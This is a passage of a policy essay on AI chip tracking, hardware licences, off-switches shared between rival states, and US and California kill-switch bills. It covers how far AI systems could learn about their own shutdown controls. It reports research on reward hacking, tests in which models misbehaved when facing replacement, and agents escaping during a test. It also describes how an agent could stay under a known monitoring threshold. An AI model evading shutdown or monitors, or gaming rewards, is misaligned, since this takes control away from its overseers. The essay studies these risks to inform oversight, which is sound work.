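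At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said the tool would no longer be optional for "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It will verify the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

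The Chip Security Act is close to passing. By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). If it becomes law, the Commerce Department will have to write rules for tracking exported AI chips, either by checking their location or by monitoring inventories. Another bill in the package would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Beijing had already denounced the package in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

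The industry's objections have been hard for outsiders to assess. In March 2026, a trade association that includes Nvidia called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

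Supporters of the Chip Security Act think its electronic checks could make American chips easier to buy. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, argues that without the checks the government must either restrict exports broadly or accept more smuggling. The bill lets the Commerce Department choose periodic audits instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company could move chips before a scheduled audit, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice.

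None of these checks can stop a chip, but a government could use them to identify which chips to stop if it also had a way to stop them. Other Americans had already proposed such a way.

### Chips that need an operating licence

*Secure, Governable Chips*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in January 2024, proposed putting a security module on each data-centre chip. The module would check that the firmware was genuine and up to date and, where the rules required an operating licence, that the licence was current. If either check failed, the module would block the chip. The manufacturer or a regulator could refuse to renew the licence if, for example, the owner had obtained the chip illegally.

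CNAS wanted buyers to know about the control. Its report says the scheme needs neither secret monitoring nor backdoors, and it recommends a public prize for finding flaws in existing chips' security features. A second report, CNAS (2024), cites the iPhone's security module as a hardware control that protects the customer as well as restricting what the device can run.

Nvidia's objection to secret backdoors doesn't apply to the CNAS scheme, but its objection to sellers keeping remote control of a product does. A Chinese company that knew how the licence worked would still depend on an American issuer to renew it. Buyers can learn from a published design that a switch exists and how secure it is, but not how a future government will use it.

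Wired (2024) noted that Nvidia's AI chips already came with secure cryptographic modules, and that researchers had used a similar module on an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden such modules against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Replacing enough of the older chips in use could take another four years.

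Later proposals are meant to make the licence harder to bypass or more useful to both sides. One would scatter thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each checking for authorisation separately, so that an attacker couldn't bypass the licence by disabling just one. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a processor attached to an AI chip that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and what it would do. They see international agreements as its most distinctive use.

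CNAS also hoped for agreements of that kind. Only a few allied countries make up the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so they could require the mechanism without anyone else's consent. That makes the scheme easier to introduce but gives China and other importers little reason to trust it.

### The transparency and security trade-off

Governments have faced a similar problem with weapons. A state that promises not to build a weapon has to let other states check, and what they see may help them attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control.

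In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. Leaving out their adjustment for time, a deal can deter cheating only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance that the cheater would lose, G is the gain from succeeding, and k is the cost of trying. If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, the right side equals 4, and the deal works only if τ is at least one-third.

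Better monitoring also reveals more about the monitored state's defences. Above some detection rate, the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If that rate is 50%, both states can accept any arrangement that detects between 33% and 50% of cheating. If it is 20%, no deal is possible, because it falls below the 33% minimum. If monitoring did not expose defences, some level of it would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

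Iraq shows how badly things can go when other countries cannot fully inspect what they are asked to trust. It had suspended its programmes to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, and their doubts contributed to the war in 2003.

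Refusing an inspection is weaker evidence of cheating between enemies than between a company and its regulator. If 20% of states are cheating, and 60% of cheating states and 50% of honest ones refuse inspection, a refusal raises the chance that a state is cheating from 20% to only 23%.

States have found it easier to limit weapons they could count from a distance. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, and the most successful limits covered only large warships, which spies could count. Coe and Vaynman found the same pattern in most Cold War agreements. The superpowers accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they thought inspectors would learn little else.

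### Two states that each promise a working off-switch

Suppose two rival states each promise to keep a working off-switch for their most powerful AI systems, and to use it if a system escapes human control. Each has reason to want the other's switch to work, since an escaped system could harm both. But each would also gain by keeping its own systems running while the other shut its systems down, and might want the ability to trigger the other's switch in a crisis.

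| What the other state would need to verify | How an enemy could use the answer |
|---|---|
| Which data centres and AI systems the promise covers | To choose targets, though satellites already show the largest sites |
| That a stop cuts every power source or every group of computers | To learn which equipment to sabotage |
| That the switch works within the promised time | To judge how long an attack could continue before a stop |
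| That nobody can bypass the switch or quietly restart the system | To look for a bypass of its own |
| Which events call for a stop | To stage one of those events and cause a false activation |

Each state needs a contact who can answer urgent questions, but not the other's credentials, the names of the people on duty, or details of what the computers are working on. No inspection could verify that the other state's leaders would order a stop.

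By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, large data centres should be fairly easy to monitor because they are few, conspicuous and often privately owned. The off-switch itself is harder to monitor because inspectors have to study the equipment that a saboteur would attack, whereas inspectors looking for a banned missile may learn about a base's defences only by accident. A data centre may also hold military work and the weights of secret models. Operators could keep inspectors out of the server halls by putting the cut-off equipment in a separate building, but the inspectors would still learn where to strike.

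### Open hardware designs

Both states could use a controller or security module with a public design. Experts in each country could look for backdoors, and neither country would have to reveal anything about its own data centres.

But even if the design is sound, the finished chip may not match it. Someone at the factory could alter the circuit, and the change might be too small to find without destroying the chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for preventing this, finds that none gives enough protection on its own, and recommends combining several. States could also choose chips at random and take them apart, or build the controller from older, simpler chips, which are much easier to examine than an AI processor.

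### Inspection by a trusted third party

An international agency could inspect both states' switches and publish only its verdicts, which would limit how much each state learned about the other's equipment. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

Inspectors need expertise, and many of the people who have it work for the companies or governments concerned. Coe and Vaynman warn that an inspection team may include spies, who could recruit informants or gather information for an attack. Iraq still feared the United States even though the inspectors there worked for the United Nations.

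An instrument could replace some of the human judgement. From 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure a sealed nuclear weapon component and show inspectors only a green or red light, but these never went into regular use. A similar instrument could check an off-switch's controller without displaying its settings. The host would still worry that the instrument was secretly recording the settings, and inspectors would worry that it was rigged to always show green.

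### Witnessed shutdown tests

Each state could let the other watch a shutdown. The visitors would choose a data centre from an agreed list at short notice, ask the operator to shut it down, and time how long that takes. The other state might not need to send anyone, since a large site gives off so much heat that a satellite could probably detect it cooling.

The superpowers did something comparable in 1988. American scientists measured a nuclear test in the Soviet Union, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada, to compare methods of estimating an explosion's size. A 1974 treaty limiting the size of such tests came into force in 1990.

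Testing randomly chosen sites makes neglect hard to hide. If 5% of the listed sites had a broken switch, 20 tests would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one, and 60 tests about a 95% chance. But no number of tests would reveal a site missing from the list. Satellite images also wouldn't show whether the off-switch had stopped a site or staff had paused the work. To tell, witnesses would have to see the command arrive and the equipment respond, which again risks revealing too much.

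Tests also interrupt service to customers or training runs, so a state could abuse its right to request them by choosing the week when its rival was about to finish an important model.

### Shared control of the credentials

The two states could instead share the keys. The table shows who could stop the systems in one of them, state A, under four rules.

| Who must sign a stop command | Can B stop A's systems against A's wishes? | Can B prevent a stop that A wants? |
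|---|---|---|
| A alone | No | No |
| Either A or B | Yes | No |
| Both A and B | No | Yes |
| Any two of A, B and a neutral body | Only with the neutral body's help | Only if the neutral body also refuses |

The last rule looks like the best compromise, but a hostile state could bribe or threaten the neutral body. With expiring licences, the second and third rules have the opposite effects. If both states had to sign every renewal, either could shut down the other's chips by not signing.

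Chip licences shared in this way could let each state enforce an agreement without sending inspectors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that licensing could encourage countries to cooperate by building confidence that others are complying. It also warns that the hardware may have to resist attacks by states. A state has years to look for a bypass in its own laboratories, and if it found one, it could keep running its chips after its rival had stopped.

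Another option is to share control only of restarting. Each state could stop its own systems alone, and its rival could neither trigger nor block a stop, but both would have to approve a restart. That would prevent a state from announcing a shutdown and quietly resuming the next day. But leaders might delay an urgent stop for fear that their rival would never let them restart. A time limit on the rival's veto, such as 30 days, would reduce that fear, but it would also let a state restart a dangerous system by waiting.

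## Should AI systems be kept from knowing about their off-switches?

When an operator publishes facts about an off-switch for customers or foreign governments, the AI system the switch is meant to stop may learn them too. That could matter if the system had goals that a shutdown would block. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that some of its models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

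### How a model could find out

A developer first trains a model to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Almost any public page could end up in that text, and future models' pretraining text will certainly include statements that off-switches exist. In September 2026, Axios quoted President Trump as saying "we always have something to stop them", and days later Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* described experts' discussions of what an emergency stop would involve and who would order one.

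Pretraining text has a cut-off date, so a model can't learn from it about anything published later. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Teaching Claude Why* when they experimented on models that Anthropic had pretrained before publishing a particular test.

A model with web access can look up newer information, as OpenAI's agents did during the July incident. An agent that handles a company's email and files may not need to search. The Jerusalem Post reports that in one test with a fictional scenario, a model learned from internal emails that the company planned to shut it down.

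An operator can block a web page or restrict a folder in minutes, but removing a fact from a model that has learned it is much harder and may require training a new model.

A developer has far more control over what a model learns than over what a human attacker learns, because the attacker chooses what to read, usually where the operator can't see. The developer selects the model's training text, can question it about what it knows, and can record its searches. But the model may have learned about the off-switch long before it had any reason to use that knowledge, and thousands of copies may share it. Some of those copies may also work inside the company, maintaining the computers that the switch depends on.

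Publishing facts about off-switches raises two separate worries, because training on text can change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. The text might give a model useful information, or it might make bad behaviour more likely.

### Do safety plans lose value when researchers post them online?

In 2022, an AI safety researcher argued that AI systems should be kept from knowing about their off-switches. Developers would probably train powerful systems on as much text as they could get, perhaps including private documents. Suppose researchers publish a plan to shut a system down and retrain it if they see a certain warning sign. A system trained on that plan could hide the sign to avoid being retrained. Researchers should therefore assume that any plan they post is compromised.

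The researcher anticipated the objection that a plan requiring secrecy is a poor plan, and replied that some contests have no good fixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, anyone who announces their next move will lose. The researcher was at least 80% confident that posting a plan reduces its value, but very unsure by how much. They suggested that the field recruit online but keep sensitive research offline, and cited the Manhattan Project, which made rapid progress in secret, as a model.

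When the researcher later reported that ChatGPT could list published safety plans and suggest how an AI might exploit them, a critic replied that nobody had doubted this. The critic thought secrecy would help only against an AI system that met three conditions:

1. Its aims conflict with ours.
2. It could do serious harm if it had read the plans.
3. It could not do similar harm without them.

The critic expected very few systems to meet both the second and third conditions, because a system clever enough to exploit the plans could probably manage without them. But secrecy would make it much harder for researchers to work together and for newcomers to join them. The researcher answered that many systems might meet both conditions if AI abilities improve gradually, and that the question needed more study.

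Secrecy is probably more useful for specific operational details than for general plans. A capable system could work out for itself that it has an off-switch, and that copying itself without permission might trigger it, so hiding those facts achieves little. But even a very capable system couldn't deduce a random 128-bit key or who is on duty tonight. It would have to find or steal that information, and secrecy makes that harder.

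Secrecy also has to do more good than the outside review it prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that public review of a design would cut the chance of a failed stop from 20% to 10%. Suppose also that publication would raise that chance by 30 percentage points for a system within the disputed range, and have no other effect. If p is the share of dangerous systems within the range, publication adds an average of 30p percentage points to the chance of a failed stop, and review removes 10. The operator should therefore publish unless p is more than one-third.

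The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superintelligent AI, is less sympathetic to calls for silence. In *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, it argues that a plan is bad if it works only when nobody criticises it online, because somebody always will. An AI smart enough to be dangerous can also work out for itself that it won't achieve its goals if someone turns it off. MIRI thinks silence would barely affect the danger and would leave people much less able to respond to it.

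MIRI's example is Grok, xAI's chatbot. One version called itself "MechaHitler", and by MIRI's account the next version inferred from posts about this that it was MechaHitler too. MIRI blames the engineers for building a model that criticism could corrupt, and thinks the critics did nothing wrong.

This is a good argument against asking the public to keep quiet, and it resembles Kerckhoffs's principle. It is weaker against a company that keeps its own alarm settings in a restricted file, since that requires nothing of anyone else. The posts about Grok, which also contained no useful secrets, are an example of the second worry.

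### Can reading about bad behaviour cause it?

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic on this question. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as tampering with the test that grades a program.

The researchers used a model to write two large sets of documents that resembled ordinary web text. One set described a fictional world in which Claude reward hacks whenever it can, and the other described one in which it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking in general terms without demonstrating it. The researchers trained several models further on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with tempting shortcuts.

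In the most capable model of the main series, the rate of reward hacking was 4.7% without either set, 9.1% after the first and 3.5% after the second. In a separate model, Haiku, the corresponding rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Two other models only partly fitted this pattern, as one did not get worse after the first set and the other did not improve after the second. More serious cheating remained rare. Haiku tried to overwrite the grading test in 0.09% of cases after the first set, up from 0.02% without it.

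After pretraining, developers normally use post-training to teach a model to be a helpful assistant. When Hu and colleagues applied realistic post-training, attempts to overwrite the test fell to zero or nearly zero. Some milder effects persisted but were much weaker.

The experiment also used far more text than anyone is likely to write about one off-switch. Most of the change happened within the first 59 million tokens, which is roughly 44 million words, or nearly 500 novels. All of this text was about the same subject and came at the end of pretraining. Hu and colleagues call their results preliminary and see no immediate safety concern for current models, though they think more capable ones might pick up such effects from ordinary training text.

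A later experiment dealt more directly with shutdown. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built small language models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. They then asked the models 4,174 questions, each offering a good action and a bad one that would help an AI pursue its own aims, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The questions were in two groups. The researchers had written the extra training documents around the situations in the first group, and they used the second to check whether the effect carried over to other situations.

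| Training text | Bad choices, first group | Bad choices, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, even though the examples made up only about 1% of the training text. They often described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it, whereas the model trained on filtered text had seen few high-stakes decisions. The advantage of the good examples survived post-training. Oddly, the model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AI also ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

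These models were far less capable than today's best, and choosing between two written answers is very different from acting as an agent. But Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect in Claude. Training it on documents about the principles Anthropic wants it to follow, and on stories about admirable AIs, reduced the rate of one kind of misbehaviour in tests from 65% to 19%. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how to expect an AI to behave.

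*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also argues that making the training text safe is not enough, and proposes inserting regular reflections on safety into it. If these results apply to shutdown, a developer worried about stories of AIs resisting shutdown could add stories of AIs accepting it, and nobody would have to stop publishing.

### Filtering out useful facts

Removing text from the training data is more promising when the worry is that a model will learn something useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a research review, describes an experiment called Deep Ignorance, in which researchers removed text related to biological hazards before training. The resulting models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and it was hard to bring out the dangerous ability through further training. Trying to make a model forget something after training may only suppress the knowledge.

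Researchers have since tried removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of each document, which does less damage to the abilities they want to preserve. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that the method would probably also work for information about how developers test and monitor models, but the experiments were on other dangerous capabilities. Tice and colleagues think filtering may still be important for technical details of monitoring, even though adding good examples improved behaviour more.

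Developers already filter training text for other reasons. The developer of the Beam model, for example, removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Facts about an off-switch may be hard to remove completely from training data because they can appear in news stories, planning documents and court records. If 10,000 pages mention a company's off-switch and a filter catches 99% of them, the model can still learn from the other 100. If the filter also wrongly flags 0.1% of a billion unrelated pages, the developer loses a million of them.

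Checking pages one at a time can also miss clues that are harmless individually but revealing together. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, notes that models can combine such clues. And a model with web access can look up whatever the filter removed.

Filtering therefore makes most sense for a small number of detailed documents, such as a controller's manual. A company can hide its own manual by not publishing it, so filtering would mainly help with documents that have leaked or that people need to read.

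A model that knows nothing about shutdown controllers is also less useful for safety work, because it will be bad at finding their flaws. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the possibility of giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. An operator could similarly reserve an unfiltered model for work on the off-switch and give it no access to the live controls.

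### What could a model do with each fact?

A model may need to know some facts about its off-switch to do its job safely. An agent cleaning up a company's network might find a small program that has been idle for months and delete it, unaware that it was the shutdown controller. Permissions should prevent this, but a clear label and an instruction to leave the program alone would also help.

| Fact | Could a capable model work it out? | Reason to tell it | What to withhold |
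|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Almost certainly | To avoid accidental damage | Nothing |
| Design | In outline | To review or repair it | Full plans, except from models doing that work |
| Location | Perhaps, from records or network traffic | To keep it away from certain machines | Addresses it has no need to use |
| Trigger conditions | In outline | To let it follow the rules | Exact thresholds |
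| Authorised people | The most senior ones | To tell it which roles can order a stop | Duty rosters and private contact details |
| Credentials | No | None | Everything |
| Test results | Not without access to records | To help it report faults accurately | Plans for future tests |
| Known flaws | Perhaps, by studying the software | To repair them | Everything, except from the model making the repair |

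Credentials are the easiest case. A model doesn't need a stop key to obey a stop command, and it should not have the restart key either. Operators should keep both keys out of any file or message the model can open, even if the model seems trustworthy, because an outsider might trick it into revealing them.

Deciding whether to disclose trigger conditions is harder because the same rule can guide a well-behaved model and help a badly behaved one avoid the switch. A company can tell its agents that copying large amounts of data without approval will lead to a pause. If it also tells them that the threshold is 10 gigabytes an hour, an agent could copy 9 gigabytes every hour without being paused.

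The company could instead choose a new threshold each hour, with every whole number from 1 to 20 equally likely. An agent that copied 9 gigabytes an hour would then set off the alarm 45% of the time in the first hour, and about 83% of the time within three hours. This works even if the agent knows how the company chooses the threshold, as long as it can't see the current one. But a legitimate job that copied 5 gigabytes in an hour would also set off the alarm a quarter of the time, so the company would need a quick way to approve ordinary work.

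Test plans need secrecy for a different reason. If a model recognises a drill, the operator may learn little from its behaviour about what it would do in a real emergency. The operator can publish the scenario afterwards, but should then assume that later models have read it and should write a new one for them.

### Keeping facts from models without keeping them from people

If a company keeps details of its off-switch off the internet so that models won't learn them, outsiders can't review those details, and a model might still find a flaw that outsiders would have caught. This secrecy also favours researchers who already work at large AI companies, who can see the details and share them with colleagues.

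Authors can try to make a document available to people but not to AI models. A website can require readers to log in, or ask the automated programs that collect training text to skip its pages. An author can also add a canary string, a distinctive run of characters that lets developers find the document and exclude it from training data. But the request and the canary string work only if developers respect them. Someone may also copy the text to another site without the canary string, and an agent that has been given a person's account can log in as that person.

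A company could also delay publishing its off-switch design. It could show the design to outside reviewers in confidence, fix the flaws they find, and publish it after collecting the training text for its next model. That model would not have learned the design in pretraining, though it could still look it up online unless the company blocked the page. The following model might well learn the design in pretraining, so the delay can be relied on for only one generation of models, and only at the company that arranged it.

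### What should a model be told?

A company can decline to tell a model something without lying to it. It could also plant false information, such as a description of an off-switch that doesn't exist. That might confuse a model trying to interfere with its shutdown, but it could make the model less likely to believe the company about other things.

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden explains why a developer might need a model to believe what it says. The developer may someday want to offer the model something in return for revealing that its aims conflict with the developer's, or for helping with safety research. The model would have good reason to doubt the offer, because developers control most of what it sees and routinely test it with invented situations.

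Finnveden still thinks it can be reasonable to mislead AI systems about the safety measures that constrain them, provided that developers are honest when they offer deals. He also suggests a way to get most of the benefit without strictly deceiving anyone. The developer can tell the model that some of what it has read about safety measures is false, without saying which parts, so that the model can't rely on any particular detail.

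This would suit an off-switch fairly well. A company could tell a model that the switch exists, which roles can order a stop, and that the company is withholding some details and may have published false ones. It could also give the model a way to report a fault or object to a stop, as long as objecting didn't delay the stop. The false details would have to stay out of anything that firefighters, inspectors or the company's own staff might use. A false wiring diagram could fool a technician as easily as a model, so withholding the real diagram without publishing a false one seems safer.

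The company could also try to make shutdown less threatening. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so retiring a model doesn't destroy it. Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, though it doesn't promise to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed generally neutral views about its retirement and asked for a standard interview process, which Anthropic then developed. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

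A model's calm answers in an interview are weak evidence of how it would act in an emergency. If a model does prefer to keep existing, a promise that a stop can be reversed might give it less reason to resist. The promise can only help if the model knows about it and believes it, which is a reason to be open about what happens after a stop.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) suggests how a company could make such promises believable. The company would reserve special tags for statements that a model can trust, and promise not to put false statements between them, with a few stated exceptions. It would block outsiders from using the tags, log each use, and regularly publish reports on whether it had followed the policy. Forethought leaves open whether to publish the tags. Publishing them would give models more evidence that the policy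 is real, but would also make the tags easier to misuse.

The draft also recommends training models on internal messages, documents and code about the honesty policy, so that the models can see whether the company follows it. Some of those records might reveal the off-switch's alarm settings or the names of people on duty. The company could remove those details and tell the models it had done so, while leaving in any evidence that it had broken a promise.

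## What would current laws and bills publish, and what would they withhold?

A legislature can require companies to publish facts about an off-switch or show them to officials in confidence. It can also promise to keep whatever companies submit out of public view. So far, American lawmakers have done more about AI safety plans in general than about off-switches. When the AI Kill Switch Act was announced in July 2026, nothing required developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to intervene, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

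### Publish, with exceptions

Several of these laws follow an approach that dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen AI companies promised there to be open about how they manage severe risks, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promised to share more details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

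California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have made a similar arrangement compulsory. Developers would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. They would also have had to publish a redacted safety plan and let the attorney general read the full version. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

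### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the homeland security secretary would have to write rules requiring such companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from producing output, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

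Some facts would be public from the start. Everyone would know that the companies covered by the law must have an off-switch. Everyone would also know that the secretary can order its use, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill lists the incidents that would justify an order:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
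- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- people lose control of the system.

The last item is very broad, covering any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. On a literal reading, that might include the case of the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Frazier and Klaassen (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The bill specifies which officials can order a shutdown, but it would not require companies to say who on their staff would carry it out.

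The government would also have to publish "voluntary standards for shutting down a covered technology" on a public website within 180 days. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle, but companies could ignore the standards and wouldn't have to say whether they followed them. The binding rules are due three months before the standards, so a company might have to install a switch before it knew what the government recommended.

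### What would outsiders learn about an untested switch?

Suppose a company installs an off-switch to comply with the Act and never tests it. The bill would work as follows:

1. Before any incident, the company has no duty to run drills, certify that the switch works or send the department a description of it.
2. If one of the listed incidents occurs, the company has 15 days after becoming aware of it to send the department a report.
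3. If the secretary orders a shutdown, the company must carry it out, tell users how it might affect them, and confirm to the department that it has obeyed.
4. After the confirmation, the department must check by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review" that the company did so.
5. The department must report to Congress on why it issued the order, what it told the company to do, and which company it was.

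An actual emergency could therefore be the first test of the switch that anyone outside the company is certain to see. The report to Congress has no deadline, and the bill doesn't require it to include how long the shutdown took or whether the switch failed on the first attempt. The company has to notify users of a shutdown order where practicable, so the news would soon reach the public.

The department could look earlier, since it would have the power to demand documents and testimony and to open investigations. But if it had a 10% chance of examining a given company's switch each year, a fault that the company never looked for would have a 59% chance of lasting at least five years.

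An off-switch that fails on its own may not count as an incident. The list of incidents includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction and interference with it, but a failure caused by a worn-out relay is neither. The company would have to report that failure only if it led to serious harm or a loss of control.

Another clause exempts companies from fines for any "technical defect" corrected within 30 days of discovery. Fines otherwise run up to $2 million a day, so a switch that had been broken for a year might cost its owner $730 million. The exemption encourages companies to repair known faults, but the bill doesn't specify whose discovery starts the 30 days. If the period starts when an inspector finds the fault, a company could skip its own tests, wait for the inspector and still avoid the fine.

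### The exemption from freedom-of-information laws

The bill would exempt "nonpublic information submitted under this section" from the Freedom of Information Act and from state, local and tribal records laws. The exemption would cover everything a company submits that isn't already public, whether or not it would help an attacker. If a company sent the department a 200-page report with ten pages on how to disable the switch, the other 190 pages would be exempt too, even if they disclosed that nobody had ever tested the switch.

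This is much broader than the exemption that kept most of the mobile network shutdown procedure secret. In that case, the government had to persuade judges that releasing the document could reasonably be expected to endanger someone. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, it would have to show only that the information was nonpublic and that a company had submitted it under the law. A judge would have no reason to ask whether the secrecy protected the public or only the company.

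There are good arguments for a broad exemption. AI companies, like the utilities that objected to publishing violators' names, may be more candid if their answers stay confidential. A narrower rule would also require officials to decide what was dangerous in each document, and they might make mistakes.

The exemption also has limits. The company could still publish its own information. The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no right to withhold records from Congress, so a committee could ask for the full reports. An inspector's notes from a visit might fall outside the exemption because the company did not submit them, though other exemptions could apply. The clause also wouldn't stop the department from publishing totals, such as how many companies had tested their switches in the past year, though the department would have to collect those numbers first.

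Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Under the current text, those voters could not find out whether a company could deliver it.

### Would the Act have covered the July incident?

The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill may not cover it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents that happen in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

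OpenAI's lawyers could therefore have argued that the company had nothing to report. The department might have replied that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill gives no such definition for "other structured testing." This gap is serious because a company may first discover that its off-switch doesn't work while testing an unreleased model.

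In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which could cover some of what this one omits.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans. California State Assembly staff called its approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047's. The law covers developers that train models with an extremely large amount of computing power, and its strictest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must each publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, decide when a model has become dangerous, and identify and respond to serious incidents.

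The law doesn't mention an off-switch, though one would be an obvious part of responding to an incident. A draft that California State Assembly staff analysed in July 2025 would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the final law doesn't require this. A company can comply by writing that it will restrict access to a dangerous model "where appropriate", from which readers would learn almost nothing about whether it can do so.

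SB 53 has the clearest rule on redactions. A developer may remove passages from a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed text for five years. For example, a company could write: "We have removed two sentences giving the thresholds at which our monitoring pauses an agent, because an agent that knew them could stay below them."

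However, SB 1047 would have given officials routine access to the full version, and this law doesn't. An unjustified redaction might come to light only if an employee reported it or the attorney general investigated. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that no disclosure law covers. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. In such a case, the state can request internal records of how long a shutdown took, but a judge may keep them sealed, and lawsuits usually come after the harm.

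SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company could face a penalty for announcing that it can stop any of its models within ten minutes when it knows it can't. The rule makes published claims more trustworthy, but it may also discourage companies from making them, because a company that says nothing about its shutdown time doesn't risk this penalty.

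Other information goes to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Large developers send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and all developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents. Members of the public can report incidents too, according to the Governor of California (2025). The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* exempts the companies' risk assessments and incident reports from the state's public records law. But from 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents with the companies' names removed. The AI Kill Switch Act has no similar requirement.

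Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about a neglected switch, because the people who maintain it will often know about a problem before their managers do. The July 2025 draft protected contractors as well as employees. The final law covers only certain employees, so it would not protect an outside electrician who found that a breaker had seized up.

### New York's RAISE Act

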